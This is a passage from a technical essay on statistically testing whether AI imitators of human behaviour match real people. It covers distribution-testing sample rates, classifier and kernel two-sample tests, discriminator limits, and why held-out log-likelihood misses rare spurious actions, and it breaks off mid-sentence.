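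Human behavior is not uniform, but a tester who knows Q can split common actions into multiple labels until the distribution looks uniform. If Q gives an action a probability of 0.7, the tester assigns it 7,000 of 10,000 labels and gives each human observation of that action one of those 7,000 at random. If P equals Q, all 10,000 labels are equally likely. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2016) extends this idea to closeness testing by using part of the data to find the common actions. The tester then compares collisions within each sample with collisions between the two samples.

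### The rates

No imitator matches people exactly, so with enough data an exact test would reject even a very good one. A *tolerant* test must also accept near-matches. The table shows how the required number of observations grows but omits constant factors, so it is better for comparing tests than for planning one.

| Test | Rate | For k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | √k/ε² | 100,000 |
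| Closeness | The larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε² | 215,000 from each source |
| Tolerant, accepting any distance up to ε/2 | k/(ε² log k) | 7,200,000 |

*Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Valiant and colleagues, 2013) established the closeness rate. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) determined how many samples tolerance requires between the extremes, up to a factor of log k. A small tolerance requires no extra samples. In the example, an identity test with about 100,000 observations can also accept any imitator whose distribution is within roughly 0.001 of people's. Beyond that, the number of extra samples depends on ε₁/ε², where ε₁ is the largest distance the test must accept.

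The number of samples needed grows slowly as the allowed error probability δ shrinks. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) proves that it scales as (√(k · log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ))/ε². With a million actions, lowering δ from 5% to one in a million roughly doubles the number of samples.

Detecting a small distance takes many more samples. In the refund example, the total variation distance was just under 0.001, even though the likelihood ratios were 1,000 and 0.01. With a million possible actions, an identity test at ε = 0.001 takes about a billion observations.

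Much of that cost is avoidable when the error lies in rare actions. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that telling a rate of 0.5 from 0.5 + ε takes about 1/ε² observations, while telling ε from 2ε takes only about 1/ε. They therefore also test *Hellinger distance*, which compares square roots of probabilities and so gives more weight to rare actions:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))² )

Suppose an imitator gives a total probability of m to actions people never take and is otherwise correct. The total variation distance is m, so the rate is √k/m². The squared Hellinger distance is about m/2, and an identity test based on it has a rate of √k/m. For 10,000 actions and m = 0.001, using Hellinger distance instead of total variation reduces the requirement from 100 million observations to 100,000. A tester who knew which actions were spurious could count them in about 3,000 observations, so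 most of the 100,000 are needed because the tester doesn't know which actions those are.

### Why the rates can't be much lower

Suppose the imitator's distribution Q is uniform over k = 1,000,000 actions and the human distribution P is uniform over a random half of them. The total variation distance is 0.5, but until an action repeats, each human observation is a new action chosen at random, exactly as it would be if P equaled Q. A sample of 200 observations would almost certainly contain no repeats in either case, so no test could do much better than guessing. By the birthday paradox, repeats become likely only when the number of observations N is near √k, or 1,000. An identity test therefore needs on the order of √k observations to detect even a large difference.

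Closeness testing needs more samples because common actions can hide differences among rare ones. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes pairs of distributions that agree on their common actions but not on their rare ones. Suppose about k^(2/3) common actions hold half the probability in both sources, and the other half covers about k rare actions, which differ between the sources. The rare actions produce about N²/k collisions. The common ones produce about N²/k^(2/3), and that number varies by about N/k^(1/3) by chance. The collisions from rare actions exceed this variation only if N is above k^(2/3). Identity testing needs fewer samples because a tester who knows Q can set the common actions aside.

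For tolerant tests, Canonne and colleagues construct two families of distributions, one close to uniform and one far from it, with matching low-order *moments*. Moments are averages of powers of the probabilities, such as squares and cubes, and they determine how many actions a tester should expect to see once, twice, three times and so on. If enough moments match, samples from the two families look alike until N is near k/log k.

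### Twenty tokens of text

A reply of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^94 forms. An identity test needs at least on the order of the square root of that number, about 10^47 observations, which is out of reach even for a large ε. *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (2022) gives the general rule that a general test needs at least on the order of v^(n/2)/ε² observations when each of n positions has v options. Each extra token therefore multiplies the requirement by about 224. Even two-token replies are too long for most human records. They can take 2.5 billion forms, so at ε = 0.1 the test needs on the order of five million observations, more than twice the number of logged actions in OmniBehavior.

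Recent work on strings has not removed this obstacle. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose comparing a language model's output with a *weighted automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that calculates a string's probability from the weights on its transitions. Their test sets a maximum length, checks that few sampled strings exceed it, and runs a tolerant test on the rest. This handles an infinite set of possible strings, but the sample size still grows exponentially with the maximum length, and they had not tried the method on a real language model. They also state a theorem that the test accepts every distance below ε and rejects every distance above it, which no finite sample can guarantee. The tolerant test they use separates only distances below ε/3 from distances above ε.

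### Why a gap in KL divergence is untestable

Total variation is a poor measure of tail fidelity, so a tester might prefer to reject imitators by KL divergence. Daskalakis and colleagues worked out which combinations of "close" and "far" are testable. One of their measures is the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ²(P, Q) = Σ (P(a) − Q(a))² / Q(a)

The table gives their main results, with the k/log k entries for a fixed ε.

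| The test must accept if | Identity, rejecting if total variation ≥ ε | Closeness, rejecting if total variation ≥ ε | Either, rejecting if KL(P‖Q) ≥ ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = Q | √k/ε² | The larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε² | Impossible |
| χ² ≤ ε²/4 | √k/ε² | k/log k | Impossible |
| KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε²/4 | k/log k | k/log k | Impossible |
| Total variation ≤ ε/2 | k/log k | k/log k | Not well defined |

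The last entry is not well defined because two distributions can be close in total variation but far apart in KL divergence.

Chi-squared tolerance requires no extra samples in identity testing, but it allows some tail errors more than others. If an imitator gives a total probability of m to spurious actions, meaning ones that nobody takes, and is otherwise correct, the chi-squared divergence is about m. At ε = 0.1, the test must accept when the divergence is at most 0.0025, so it must accept an imitator that takes spurious actions about 0.25% of the time. Underestimating the probability of a real action can add much more to the divergence. In the refund example, the missing lawsuits alone contribute about 0.1.

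The "impossible" entries come from the paper's Theorem 7, which proves that no test with a finite sample can distinguish P = Q from KL(P‖Q) ≥ ε². The proof uses two actions. Suppose the imitator always takes the first, so Q = (1, 0), and people either do the same, so P = Q, or take the second with probability δ, so P = (1 − δ, δ). In the latter case, the KL divergence is infinite for any δ > 0, because the imitator gives zero probability to an action people sometimes take. Seeing that action even once takes about 1/δ observations. For any sample size fixed in advance, δ can therefore be so small that the action will almost certainly not appear, which makes the samples from the two cases identical.

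The proof is about human actions that the imitator omits. It applies directly to truncated language models, which give many tokens zero probability. For other imitators it is a worst case, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that if Q is uniform, about √k observations are enough to test for a KL gap. An imitator that gives every action some probability must severely underestimate a rare action for that action to add much to the gap. If people take an action once in 10,000 times, the imitator would have to give it a probability of about 10^−48 for it to add 0.01 nats.

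Overestimated actions cause a similar problem in the other direction of KL. Let Q be (1 − m, m), and let P be either equal to Q or (1, 0). In the second case KL(Q‖P) is infinite, while KL(P‖Q) is only about m. As with any single event, telling the two cases apart takes about 3/m observations, which grows without limit as m shrinks. But m is part of Q, so the tester can calculate how many observations to collect. For an omitted action, the required number depends on δ, which is part of P, so the tester never knows whether the record is long enough.

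### Using what the tester knows about Q

The rate √k/ε² is for the hardest possible Q, which is the uniform distribution. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, replace √k with a quantity that depends on the particular Q:

(Σ Q(a)^(2/3))^(3/2) / ε²

Suppose Q gives one action a probability of 0.9 and each of 100,000 others a probability of one in a million. At ε = 0.1, this formula gives about 3,600 observations, compared with 32,000 for a uniform distribution over the same actions.

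Text benefits much more, but the comparison would still take trillions of human replies to the same context. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 19.3 on its own Reddit comments. If that held at every token, a 20-token reply would have a perplexity of 19.3^20, and the quantity that replaces √k would be at least the square root of this, or about 7 × 10^12, which is far below 10^47.

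Part of the saving comes from ignoring detail in the tail. Valiant and Valiant's test pools the rarest actions, up to a total Q-probability of ε/8, and checks only whether people take the pool as a whole too often. For all other actions except the most common one, it adds up

((X − N · Q(a))² − X) / Q(a)^(2/3)

where X is the number of times people took action a. If N · Q(a) is far below one, a single occurrence adds almost nothing, because 1² − 1 is zero. In the section on counts, one occurrence in a million observations of an action with a Q of one in a billion was strong evidence of underestimation. Here it barely registers.

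### Getting more from each source

When the imitator's probabilities are unavailable, extra samples from it can partly replace them. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the tester draws M samples from the imitator, with M at least the closeness rate, it needs about k/(√M · ε²) human observations, but never fewer than √k/ε². For a million actions and ε = 0.1, raising M from 215,000 to a million lowers the human requirement from 215,000 to 100,000. More samples from the imitator would not lower it further. The full benefit requires M to be about k, which is impossible for long replies.

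Records of human behavior can also include bot activity. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) studies the case where only a share λ of the samples is genuine and the tester can check individual samples. It proves that closeness testing with N samples, where N is at most k/100, requires at least on the order of k²/(N² · ε⁴ · λ³) checks. Collecting ten times as many records might therefore reduce the number of checks needed to a hundredth.

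The comparison would be easy if we knew each action's exact probability under both P and Q. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) studies testers that can both sample from the unknown distribution and look up the probability of any outcome. The total variation distance is the average, over actions drawn from P, of 1 − Q(a)/P(a), with negative values counted as zero. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so about 1/ε² draws are enough to estimate the distance to within ε, however large k is.

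*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare two language models. For replies of n tokens, the method needs about n/ε² queries for next-token probabilities, or 200,000 for 20 tokens at ε = 0.01. A developer could use it to check whether compressing an imitator had changed its behavior. It can't compare an imitator with people, because nobody can look up P(a). Price and colleagues also found that the same model can return slightly different probabilities depending on the software and which other requests it is processing, so even Q may be known only approximately.

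Another option is *conditional sampling*, in which the tester fixes part of an outcome and samples the rest. *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (2019) explains that the number of samples needed can then grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of positions. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) applies the idea to distributions over strings.

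The tester could show many participants the same opening words and record what each writes next. Price and colleagues' method for this kind of access takes about n²K/ε² responses, ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the largest number of possible next tokens. With n = 20 tokens, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, it takes 800,000 responses, which a large study could collect. But allowing only 20 possible next tokens excludes rare continuations, and allowing all 50,000 raises the total to two billion responses. People may also continue someone else's sentence differently from their own.

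### Assuming structure or testing less

If both distributions belong to a simple family, the tester can compare a few features instead of every action. For example, Valiant and Valiant cite a result that replaces √k with √t if the distribution is constant within each of t intervals. With 20 intervals of braking force and ε = 0.1, the rate is about 450 observations.

A *Bayesian network* is another such family, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a result that if two networks with the same structure differ, they also differ noticeably on some small group of variables. The tester can therefore check small groups, and the number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. But the assumed structure may fail in the tail. For example, a network fitted to ordinary driving might have no link between braking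 and swerving, and the record would contain few emergencies in which the mistake would show.

Grouping actions into coarser categories requires no such assumption. With 30 kinds of customer request, an identity test at ε = 0.01 takes about 55,000 observations. Merging actions never increases the total variation distance, so if the distributions over categories differ, the original distributions must differ too. A match between the category distributions gives no information about the probabilities within a category.

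Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, generalize this by choosing a set of yes-or-no rules in advance, such as all small decision trees. The test is only required to reject when the rate of yes answers under some rule differs by more than ε between the two distributions. About d/ε² observations are enough, where d is the *VC dimension* of the set, the largest number of actions that its rules can label in every possible combination of yes and no. This bound does not depend on the number of possible actions. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the test needs about a million observations whether the replies are two tokens long or two hundred.

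However, the guarantee only limits differences in rates, so it is weak for rare actions. If a rule picks out behavior that the imitator shows once in 100,000 times and people never show, ε must be below 0.00001 to detect the difference, which raises the bound to about a trillion observations for d = 100. A tester who chose that one rule in advance would need only about 300,000 observations.

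## Training a discriminator to tell imitator from human

A tester who doesn't know which rule to check can train a program to look for one. A *discriminator* is a classifier, learned or human, that guesses whether an action came from a person or the imitator. Human and learned discriminators notice different things, but a learned one can examine millions of actions. If it guesses reliably better than chance on actions outside its training set, P and Q differ.

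### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of human and imitator actions, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
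5. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least this high if P equals Q.

If P equals Q, an action contains no information about its label, so each guess has a 50% chance of being right, whatever the classifier learned. Over n test cases, the accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 10,000 test cases, the standard deviation is half a percentage point, and an accuracy above about 50.8% is significant at the 5% level.

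The test set has to be separate because a flexible discriminator can memorize its training labels. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) notes that accuracy on the training data is too optimistic. All of one person's actions should also go on the same side of the split, or the discriminator may learn to recognize individual people instead of human behavior. The discriminator should see the context of each action. The imitator should act in the same contexts as the people did, or the discriminator may only learn to tell the contexts apart.

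*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two drawbacks of testing with a classifier. The data used for training can't contribute to the test result, and counting each guess as simply right or wrong makes the test less sensitive. A tester can avoid the second drawback by using the classifier's score, which is its estimated probability that an action came from the imitator. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the test labels many times and records how often the shuffled labels separate the scores at least as well as the real ones do. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) proves that this p-value is valid for independent test data however poor the learned score is, so a bad discriminator misses differences but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

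### Kernel tests

*Kernel tests* don't require training a classifier. The tester chooses a kernel, k, which is a function that measures how similar two actions are. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, give the formula for the best-known one, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(imitator, imitator) − 2 · average k(human, imitator)

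If P equals Q, the three averages are the same and the result is zero. The tester can again get a p-value by shuffling the labels.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared the two approaches on research papers from different fields, such as neuroscience and deep learning. In five pairs of fields, their neural-network classifier detected the difference between the fields in every trial, while a standard MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair.

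Diefenbacher and colleagues warn that kernel tests can miss differences confined to a small part of the distribution. Suppose an imitator gives a total probability of m to spurious actions and is otherwise correct. MMD² is then proportional to m², and is at most 2m² if the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1. For m = 0.001, this upper limit is two in a million. With N observations from each source, the chance variation in MMD² is on the order of 1/N, so a test with a general-purpose kernel needs N to be on the order of a million.

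### The best possible discriminator

Imagine a discriminator that knows P and Q exactly and sees one action, which is equally likely to have come from either source. Its best guess is the source that gives the action the higher probability. Since the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them, its accuracy is

½ · Σ max(P(a), Q(a)) = ½ + ½ · (total variation distance)

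Accuracy therefore depends on differences between probabilities, not on their ratios. In the refund example, no discriminator can be right more than 50.05% of the time, even though the likelihood ratio for blank messages is 1,000.

The result is the same for an imitator that gives a total probability of 0.001 to spurious actions and is otherwise correct. The best discriminator attributes an action to the imitator if it belongs to the spurious set and to a person if it doesn't. It is right about every human action and wrong about 99.9% of the imitator's, which gives an accuracy of 50.05%. Using Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, the number of test cases needed to detect this with 80% probability at the 5% level is

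n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / (2 × 0.0005))² ≈ 6.2 million

Half of these are human actions. A tester who already knew the spurious set and simply counted would need only about 3,000.

### Counting only the most suspicious actions

The perfect discriminator in this example has already found the spurious set. It needs millions of test cases only because the test also scores its guesses outside that set. There it always guesses "human", so its accuracy depends mostly on how many test cases happen to be human.

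The tester can remove this noise by setting a high score threshold before looking at the test data, then counting only the actions above it. With equal numbers of human and imitator test actions, an action above the threshold is equally likely to come from either source if P equals Q. If exactly five actions exceed it and all come from the imitator, the p-value is 1/32, or about 3%. If the imitator takes spurious actions with probability 0.001, about 6,700 test actions from each source give an 80% chance of seeing at least five. The tester would need only about 3,000 human actions after drawing a million from the imitator to measure how often its actions exceed the threshold.

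No discriminator can get around the earlier minimum of about 2.3/m human observations for a set with probability m.

The discriminator adds a way to find the set, but it needs examples to learn from. If the training data includes 5,000 imitator actions, about five will come from a set with a probability of 0.001. If all five are blank messages, the discriminator can easily learn the pattern, but if they are unrelated pieces of nonsense, it probably can't. Drawing more training actions from the imitator helps.

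Das, Favaro and colleagues (2023), in *How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks*, show that a classifier's extreme scores can reveal flaws in a copied dataset even when its overall performance is close to guessing. They took simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, and made a flawed copy of the data by removing every jet above a certain mass. They then trained classifiers on 100,000 jets from each dataset. The classifiers' AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random jet from the original above a random jet from the copy, was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the jets that the classifiers most confidently assigned to the original were all heavy jets missing from the copy. When another copy had too many heavy jets, the scores at the opposite extreme identified the excess.

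Das and colleagues had to combine the outputs of 25 classifiers to get stable scores. Their simulator could supply as much reference data as they needed, whereas a tester of human behavior has a fixed record.

### Why estimated ratios are worst in the tail

A discriminator can also estimate the likelihood ratio of each action. If D(a) is the probability that action a came from the imitator, the best possible value is Q(a) / (P(a) + Q(a)), so

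Q(a) / P(a) = D(a) / (1 − D(a))

The discriminator's ratio estimates are least reliable for rare actions, the ones that matter most for testing tail fidelity, partly because of the training loss. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (Zellinger, 2024) shows that the usual losses, including the logistic loss, put more weight on estimating small ratios accurately than large ones. In the refund example, if a classifier estimates the ratio for blank messages as 100 instead of 1,000, its average logistic loss rises by only about three millionths of a nat. Zellinger designed losses that put more weight on large ratios, and they improved average results on 484 tasks in adapting models to new data.

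But a better loss can't make up for missing human data. A record of 10,000 human actions will almost certainly contain no blank messages, so the data would be about as consistent with an infinite ratio as with a ratio of 1,000, and the estimate depends mainly on how the classifier extrapolates. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) reports that even for two simple bell curves, the estimated ratio can be far too low where the denominator is close to zero.

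More data may improve estimates of the density ratio only slowly. In a one-dimensional example with two very different distributions, *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that an exponential increase in sample size reduced the error only linearly. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) found that a standard estimator usually failed when the ratio had no upper limit, even with large samples. It suggests that highly variable data from the tail may be the cause.

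Some researchers estimate a *relative density ratio* instead, which *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2021) defines, in this notation, as

Q(a) / (α · Q(a) + (1 − α) · P(a))

For α above zero, the relative density ratio never exceeds 1/α, which makes it easier to estimate. But it also shrinks the differences between large likelihood ratios, which matter for rare actions. With α = ½, a likelihood ratio of 100 becomes 1.980, a ratio of 1,000 becomes 1.998 and an infinite ratio becomes 2.

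*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates the relative ratio and then converts it to the ordinary one. Near the top of the relative ratio's range, this conversion greatly magnifies small errors. Estimating 1.980 instead of 1.998, for example, changes the ordinary ratio from 1,000 to 100. The method's guarantees also assume that the ordinary ratio exists and isn't too extreme on average, so they don't cover actions that people never take. It is safer to use a discriminator's scores to choose which actions to examine, then estimate their rates by counting them in fresh data.

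### When the discriminator finds nothing

A significant result is strong evidence that the two sources differ, though the difference may be as trivial as a double space after each period. A result near chance is harder to interpret because, as Diefenbacher and colleagues point out, either the imitator is good or the classifier has failed to learn the relevant differences.

One suggested check on the classifier is to weight each of the imitator's samples by its estimated P/Q, the sample's probability under real human behavior divided by its probability under the imitator, and then compare the weighted samples with the real data. If simple summaries such as averages still differ, the classifier is unreliable. If they match, the classifier may still be wrong about combinations of features or rare cases.

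A tester can also plant errors, much as Das and colleagues did. For example, the tester could replace one in 1,000 actions in a copy of the human record with blank messages, then train a discriminator to tell the copy from other human data. If the discriminator misses the blank messages, its failure to find anything wrong with the imitator is weak evidence that the imitator matches humans. Catching them shows only that the discriminator can detect errors of that kind.

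Research on *generative adversarial networks* (GANs) showed early on that a discriminator can miss large differences. In a GAN, one network generates images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, and training continues until the discriminator can do no better than guess. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that this can happen while the generated distribution is still far from the real one.

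Arora and colleagues show that a random sample of real images can look almost the same as the full distribution to every discriminator of a given design. If the design has p parameters, a sample size roughly proportional to p · log(p)/ε² keeps the difference in scores to at most ε. A generator that only replayed those images could therefore fool all of these discriminators. An imitator that only replayed a similar sample of human actions would leave out almost all of the rare ones.

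Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested for this problem in practice using a *birthday-paradox test*, a form of collision counting. They generated a batch of faces, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those by eye for duplicates. For two kinds of GAN, a batch of about 400 faces had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. This suggests that each could produce only about 400², or 160,000, different faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so images in the training data. In a rough experiment, variety increased with discriminator size before leveling off.

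The test can be misleading if a few outputs are very common. A generator that produced one face 10% of the time would often repeat it within 20 samples, even if its other faces varied widely. Arora and Zhang also found that 43 of 900 bedroom images from one GAN contained the same corrupted pattern, so training against a discriminator had left about 5% of the probability on images unlike any real bedroom. Image generators have improved greatly since 2017, but the theorem still applies to any discriminator of limited size.

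### Tests of human simulators in 2026

Discriminators can easily spot current simulated users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language-model simulators on coding and writing tasks. For each task, the researchers took 5,000 real conversations between people and an AI assistant, extracted each user's goal and had every simulator pursue the same goals. A language model then described the user's behavior in each conversation, including how they made requests and responded to the assistant, and another model turned the descriptions into lists of numbers.

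A simple linear classifier used these numbers to separate real users from simulated ones. Its accuracy ranged from 90.9% to 99.6%, averaged over five random splits with 80% of the data used for training. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, was the hardest to tell from real users, though its training data overlapped with the test conversations. By the accuracy formula, even 90.9% implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.82.

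Part of this distance may come from the setup. The simulated users talked to a different assistant than the real users did, and people may respond differently to different assistants. The simulators could also end a conversation with a special signal, and words related to termination were among those that distinguished one simulator's behavior from real users'. But many of the differences were in ordinary behavior. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played a user with a coding task, it was too friendly and grateful, and it rarely gave the terse commands that people give.

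The data representation also made a large difference. Mehri and colleagues sorted conversations into 500 clusters and measured the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between simulated and real users. For the simulator gemma-4-31B-it on coding tasks, the divergence was 0.044 when they clustered the raw conversations and 0.297 when they clustered the descriptions of behavior. A tester who used only the raw text could have concluded that the simulator was nearly human.

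Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short psychological tasks to three AI agents and 97 people, and examined both how well they did and how they carried out the tasks. On 13 tasks the agents performed about as well as people, so a classifier given only performance had an average AUC of 0.55. A classifier given *process features*, such as how often someone repeats a choice after it pays off, had an average AUC of 0.88.

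They also tested Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. They trained a classifier to separate people from eight other models on three tasks, then applied it to Centaur. Centaur passed as human in 44% of runs, while none of the other models passed in more than about 18%. Training on human choices made the behavior more human, but the classifier wasn't trained on Centaur's behavior. A classifier trained to recognize Centaur might catch it more often, so the 44% doesn't measure how closely Centaur matches people.

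Neither study provides much evidence about rare actions. A behavior that a simulator shows once in 10,000 conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 5,000. In the psychology study, 97 people completed at most ten trials of each task, or at most 970 trials per task. Even if these trials were independent, never seeing a behavior in them would only rule out a human rate above about 0.3% per trial.

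A large difference between the imitator's common behavior and that of humans also makes rare errors harder to find. If the imitator is usually too polite, the most suspicious scores will mostly go to polite actions, and the occasional nonsense reply may not stand out. The tester can remove tone from the data before training the discriminator, or compare the two sources only within an unusual category chosen in advance, such as messages that mention a lawsuit. An imitator that is easy to recognize by its politeness could also still threaten lawsuits at the right rate.

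### Training an imitator against a discriminator

Developers can use a discriminator to both test and improve an imitator, but the improvement may be specific to what that discriminator measures. Rmus and colleagues fine-tuned five models to match the human averages of the process features their classifier used. They compared these with models fine-tuned only to predict people's individual choices. The table shows how often each group passed as human, averaged over the five models.

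| Test | Trained to match process features | Trained only on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Features used in training | 66% | 42% |
| Other features of the same task | 39% | 34% |
| A different task | 20% | 17% |

The best model passed 90.5% of the time on the features it had trained on. But most of the advantage over ordinary imitation disappeared when the classifier used other features or the model performed a different task. A developer who saw only the first result would have greatly overestimated how humanlike the models were.

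This happened even though the developers were targeting a set of averages, not the classifier. Training an imitator directly against a discriminator gives it even more opportunity to learn non-human behavior that the discriminator fails to detect. Choosing the version with the best discriminator score from many versions of an imitator has a similar effect, even though none of them was trained against the discriminator. In either case, the discriminator is no longer an independent test.

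*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes one remedy, which is to train a new discriminator after the generator is finished. The tester trains it on part of a held-out dataset and scores it on the rest. For an imitator, this means reserving human actions that nobody has used for training, for choosing between versions, or for earlier tests.

Training a new discriminator on fresh data may not be enough to catch an imitator that has learned to fool the old one. The result of Arora and colleagues covers every discriminator of a given design, so the imitator may also fool a newly trained copy. The new discriminator should therefore be larger or use different features, and the tester should plant rare errors in human data to check that the discriminator can find them.

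## Why held-out log-likelihood misses overestimated rare actions

Training a discriminator takes work, and developers already have a simpler score, based on the probability that the imitator gives to human actions it has not trained on. *Held-out log-likelihood* is the average logarithm of that probability over n such actions:

held-out log-likelihood = (1/n) · Σ log Q(action | context)

The held-out loss is the held-out log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.3 nats corresponds to a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 10, the same as guessing evenly among ten options.

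Every term in the sum is for an action that somebody took. If nobody in the record sent a blank message, the probability Q gives to blank messages doesn't appear in the sum. Overestimating that probability worsens the score only indirectly, by leaving less probability for other actions.

### What contamination costs

Suppose an imitator is perfect except that a share ε of its actions are ones no human takes:

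Q(a) = (1 − ε) · P(a) + ε · S(a)

Here S is the distribution of the spurious actions. For any action that people take, S(a) is zero and Q(a) is (1 − ε) times P(a), so the loss rises by −log(1 − ε). With ε = 0.001, the increase is about 0.001 nats, which raises a perplexity of 10 to 10.01. The increase is the same whether the spurious actions are harmless or disastrous.

A rise that small is hard to distinguish from sampling error, because loss varies widely between actions, from a fraction of a nat for common ones to more than ten nats for rare ones. If the standard deviation is 2 nats, the average over 100,000 human actions has a standard error of 0.006 nats, six times the rise caused by the contamination. Detecting that rise with 80% probability at the 5% level would take about 25 million human actions, while a tester who knew which actions to count would need about 3,000.

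Even 25 million would be enough only if the tester knew what the loss ought to be. The expected loss is

H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where H(P) is the *entropy* of human behavior, the loss that a perfect imitator would have. A loss of 2.301 nats could come from a perfect imitator of people whose entropy is 2.301, or from a contaminated imitator of people whose entropy is 2.300. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, note that the entropy of whole sequences is impossible to estimate from samples of practical size without strong assumptions about their structure.

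The loss can still rank imitators, because H(P) is the same for every imitator tested on the same data. Testing two imitators on the same human actions also removes much of the noise. If one is a contaminated copy of the other, its loss is 0.001 nats higher on every action. But two real imitators also differ in how well they predict common actions, and an imitator that lowers its loss by 0.002 nats this way will rank higher despite taking a spurious action once in 1,000 times.

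### Noise in 99% of samples

In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) give an extreme example, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. They mix a good image model with white noise so that 99% of the mixture's samples are noise. The mixture still gives each real image at least a hundredth of the probability the original model gave it, so the loss rises by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats per image. The losses of competing models can differ by thousands of nats, even for 32-by-32-pixel images.

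The same calculation applies to long replies. The table assumes replies of 1,000 tokens and a perplexity of 10 for the perfect imitator.

| Share of replies that are noise | Extra loss per reply, in nats | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 10.00001 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 10.001 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 10.007 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 10.046 |

Most developers would treat 10.046 and 10 as the same result, yet one of these imitators almost never produces a human reply.

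Omitting a human action can have the opposite effect. Theis and colleagues point out that a lookup table of stored training images produces convincing samples but assigns low likelihood to new images. Similarly, a program that replays recorded human replies never writes anything inhuman, but its loss is infinite if the test data contains even one reply it has not stored. As with KL divergence, the penalty is this severe only when Q is zero or extremely close to it.

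Averaging over a long sequence can hide a single error too. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy strings of bits. They proved that if a common type of language model confidently copies arbitrarily long stretches of some string, it copies some other long strings wrongly with almost the same average loss. Their experiments compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, the models became less likely to copy the final 1, but the average losses on the two strings converged.

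### Actions in contexts the imitator creates

Held-out likelihood tests the imitator only in contexts that people created. During the test, the imitator predicts each action from what the person actually did before it, but a deployed imitator has to continue from its own earlier actions, including any that a person would not have taken.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found that Centaur, a model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, performed very differently when predicting recorded choices than when making its own. In one task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 choices, these rates swap. Centaur predicted the next choice in recorded sequences better than Llama 3.1 70B did. But when each model made all the choices itself, Centaur adapted less to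 the swap than Llama did, and in some runs it chose the same option throughout.

A simple rule that usually repeats the previous choice has the same problem. It predicts most choices well because participants usually repeat their previous choice. When it generates choices on its own, it keeps repeating the same one and doesn't respond to the swap.

The recorded sequences in this task came from a program that updates its estimate of each option after every reward and chooses according to a known formula. Because a program made the choices instead of a person, the researchers could calculate P.

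### Synthetic humans with known probabilities

With a synthetic human, a tester can compare Q with P for any action, including actions that never appear in the data. The artificial language of LeBrun and colleagues works this way. Its source was a medium-sized GPT-2 model sampled at a temperature of 0.85, and the imitators were new GPT-2 models of three sizes and an older type of network, an LSTM. The error for each sentence was the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, Q/P. As described earlier, genuine sentences came out too improbable, especially rare ones, and badly damaged sentences came out too probable. The rest of the study helps to explain these errors:

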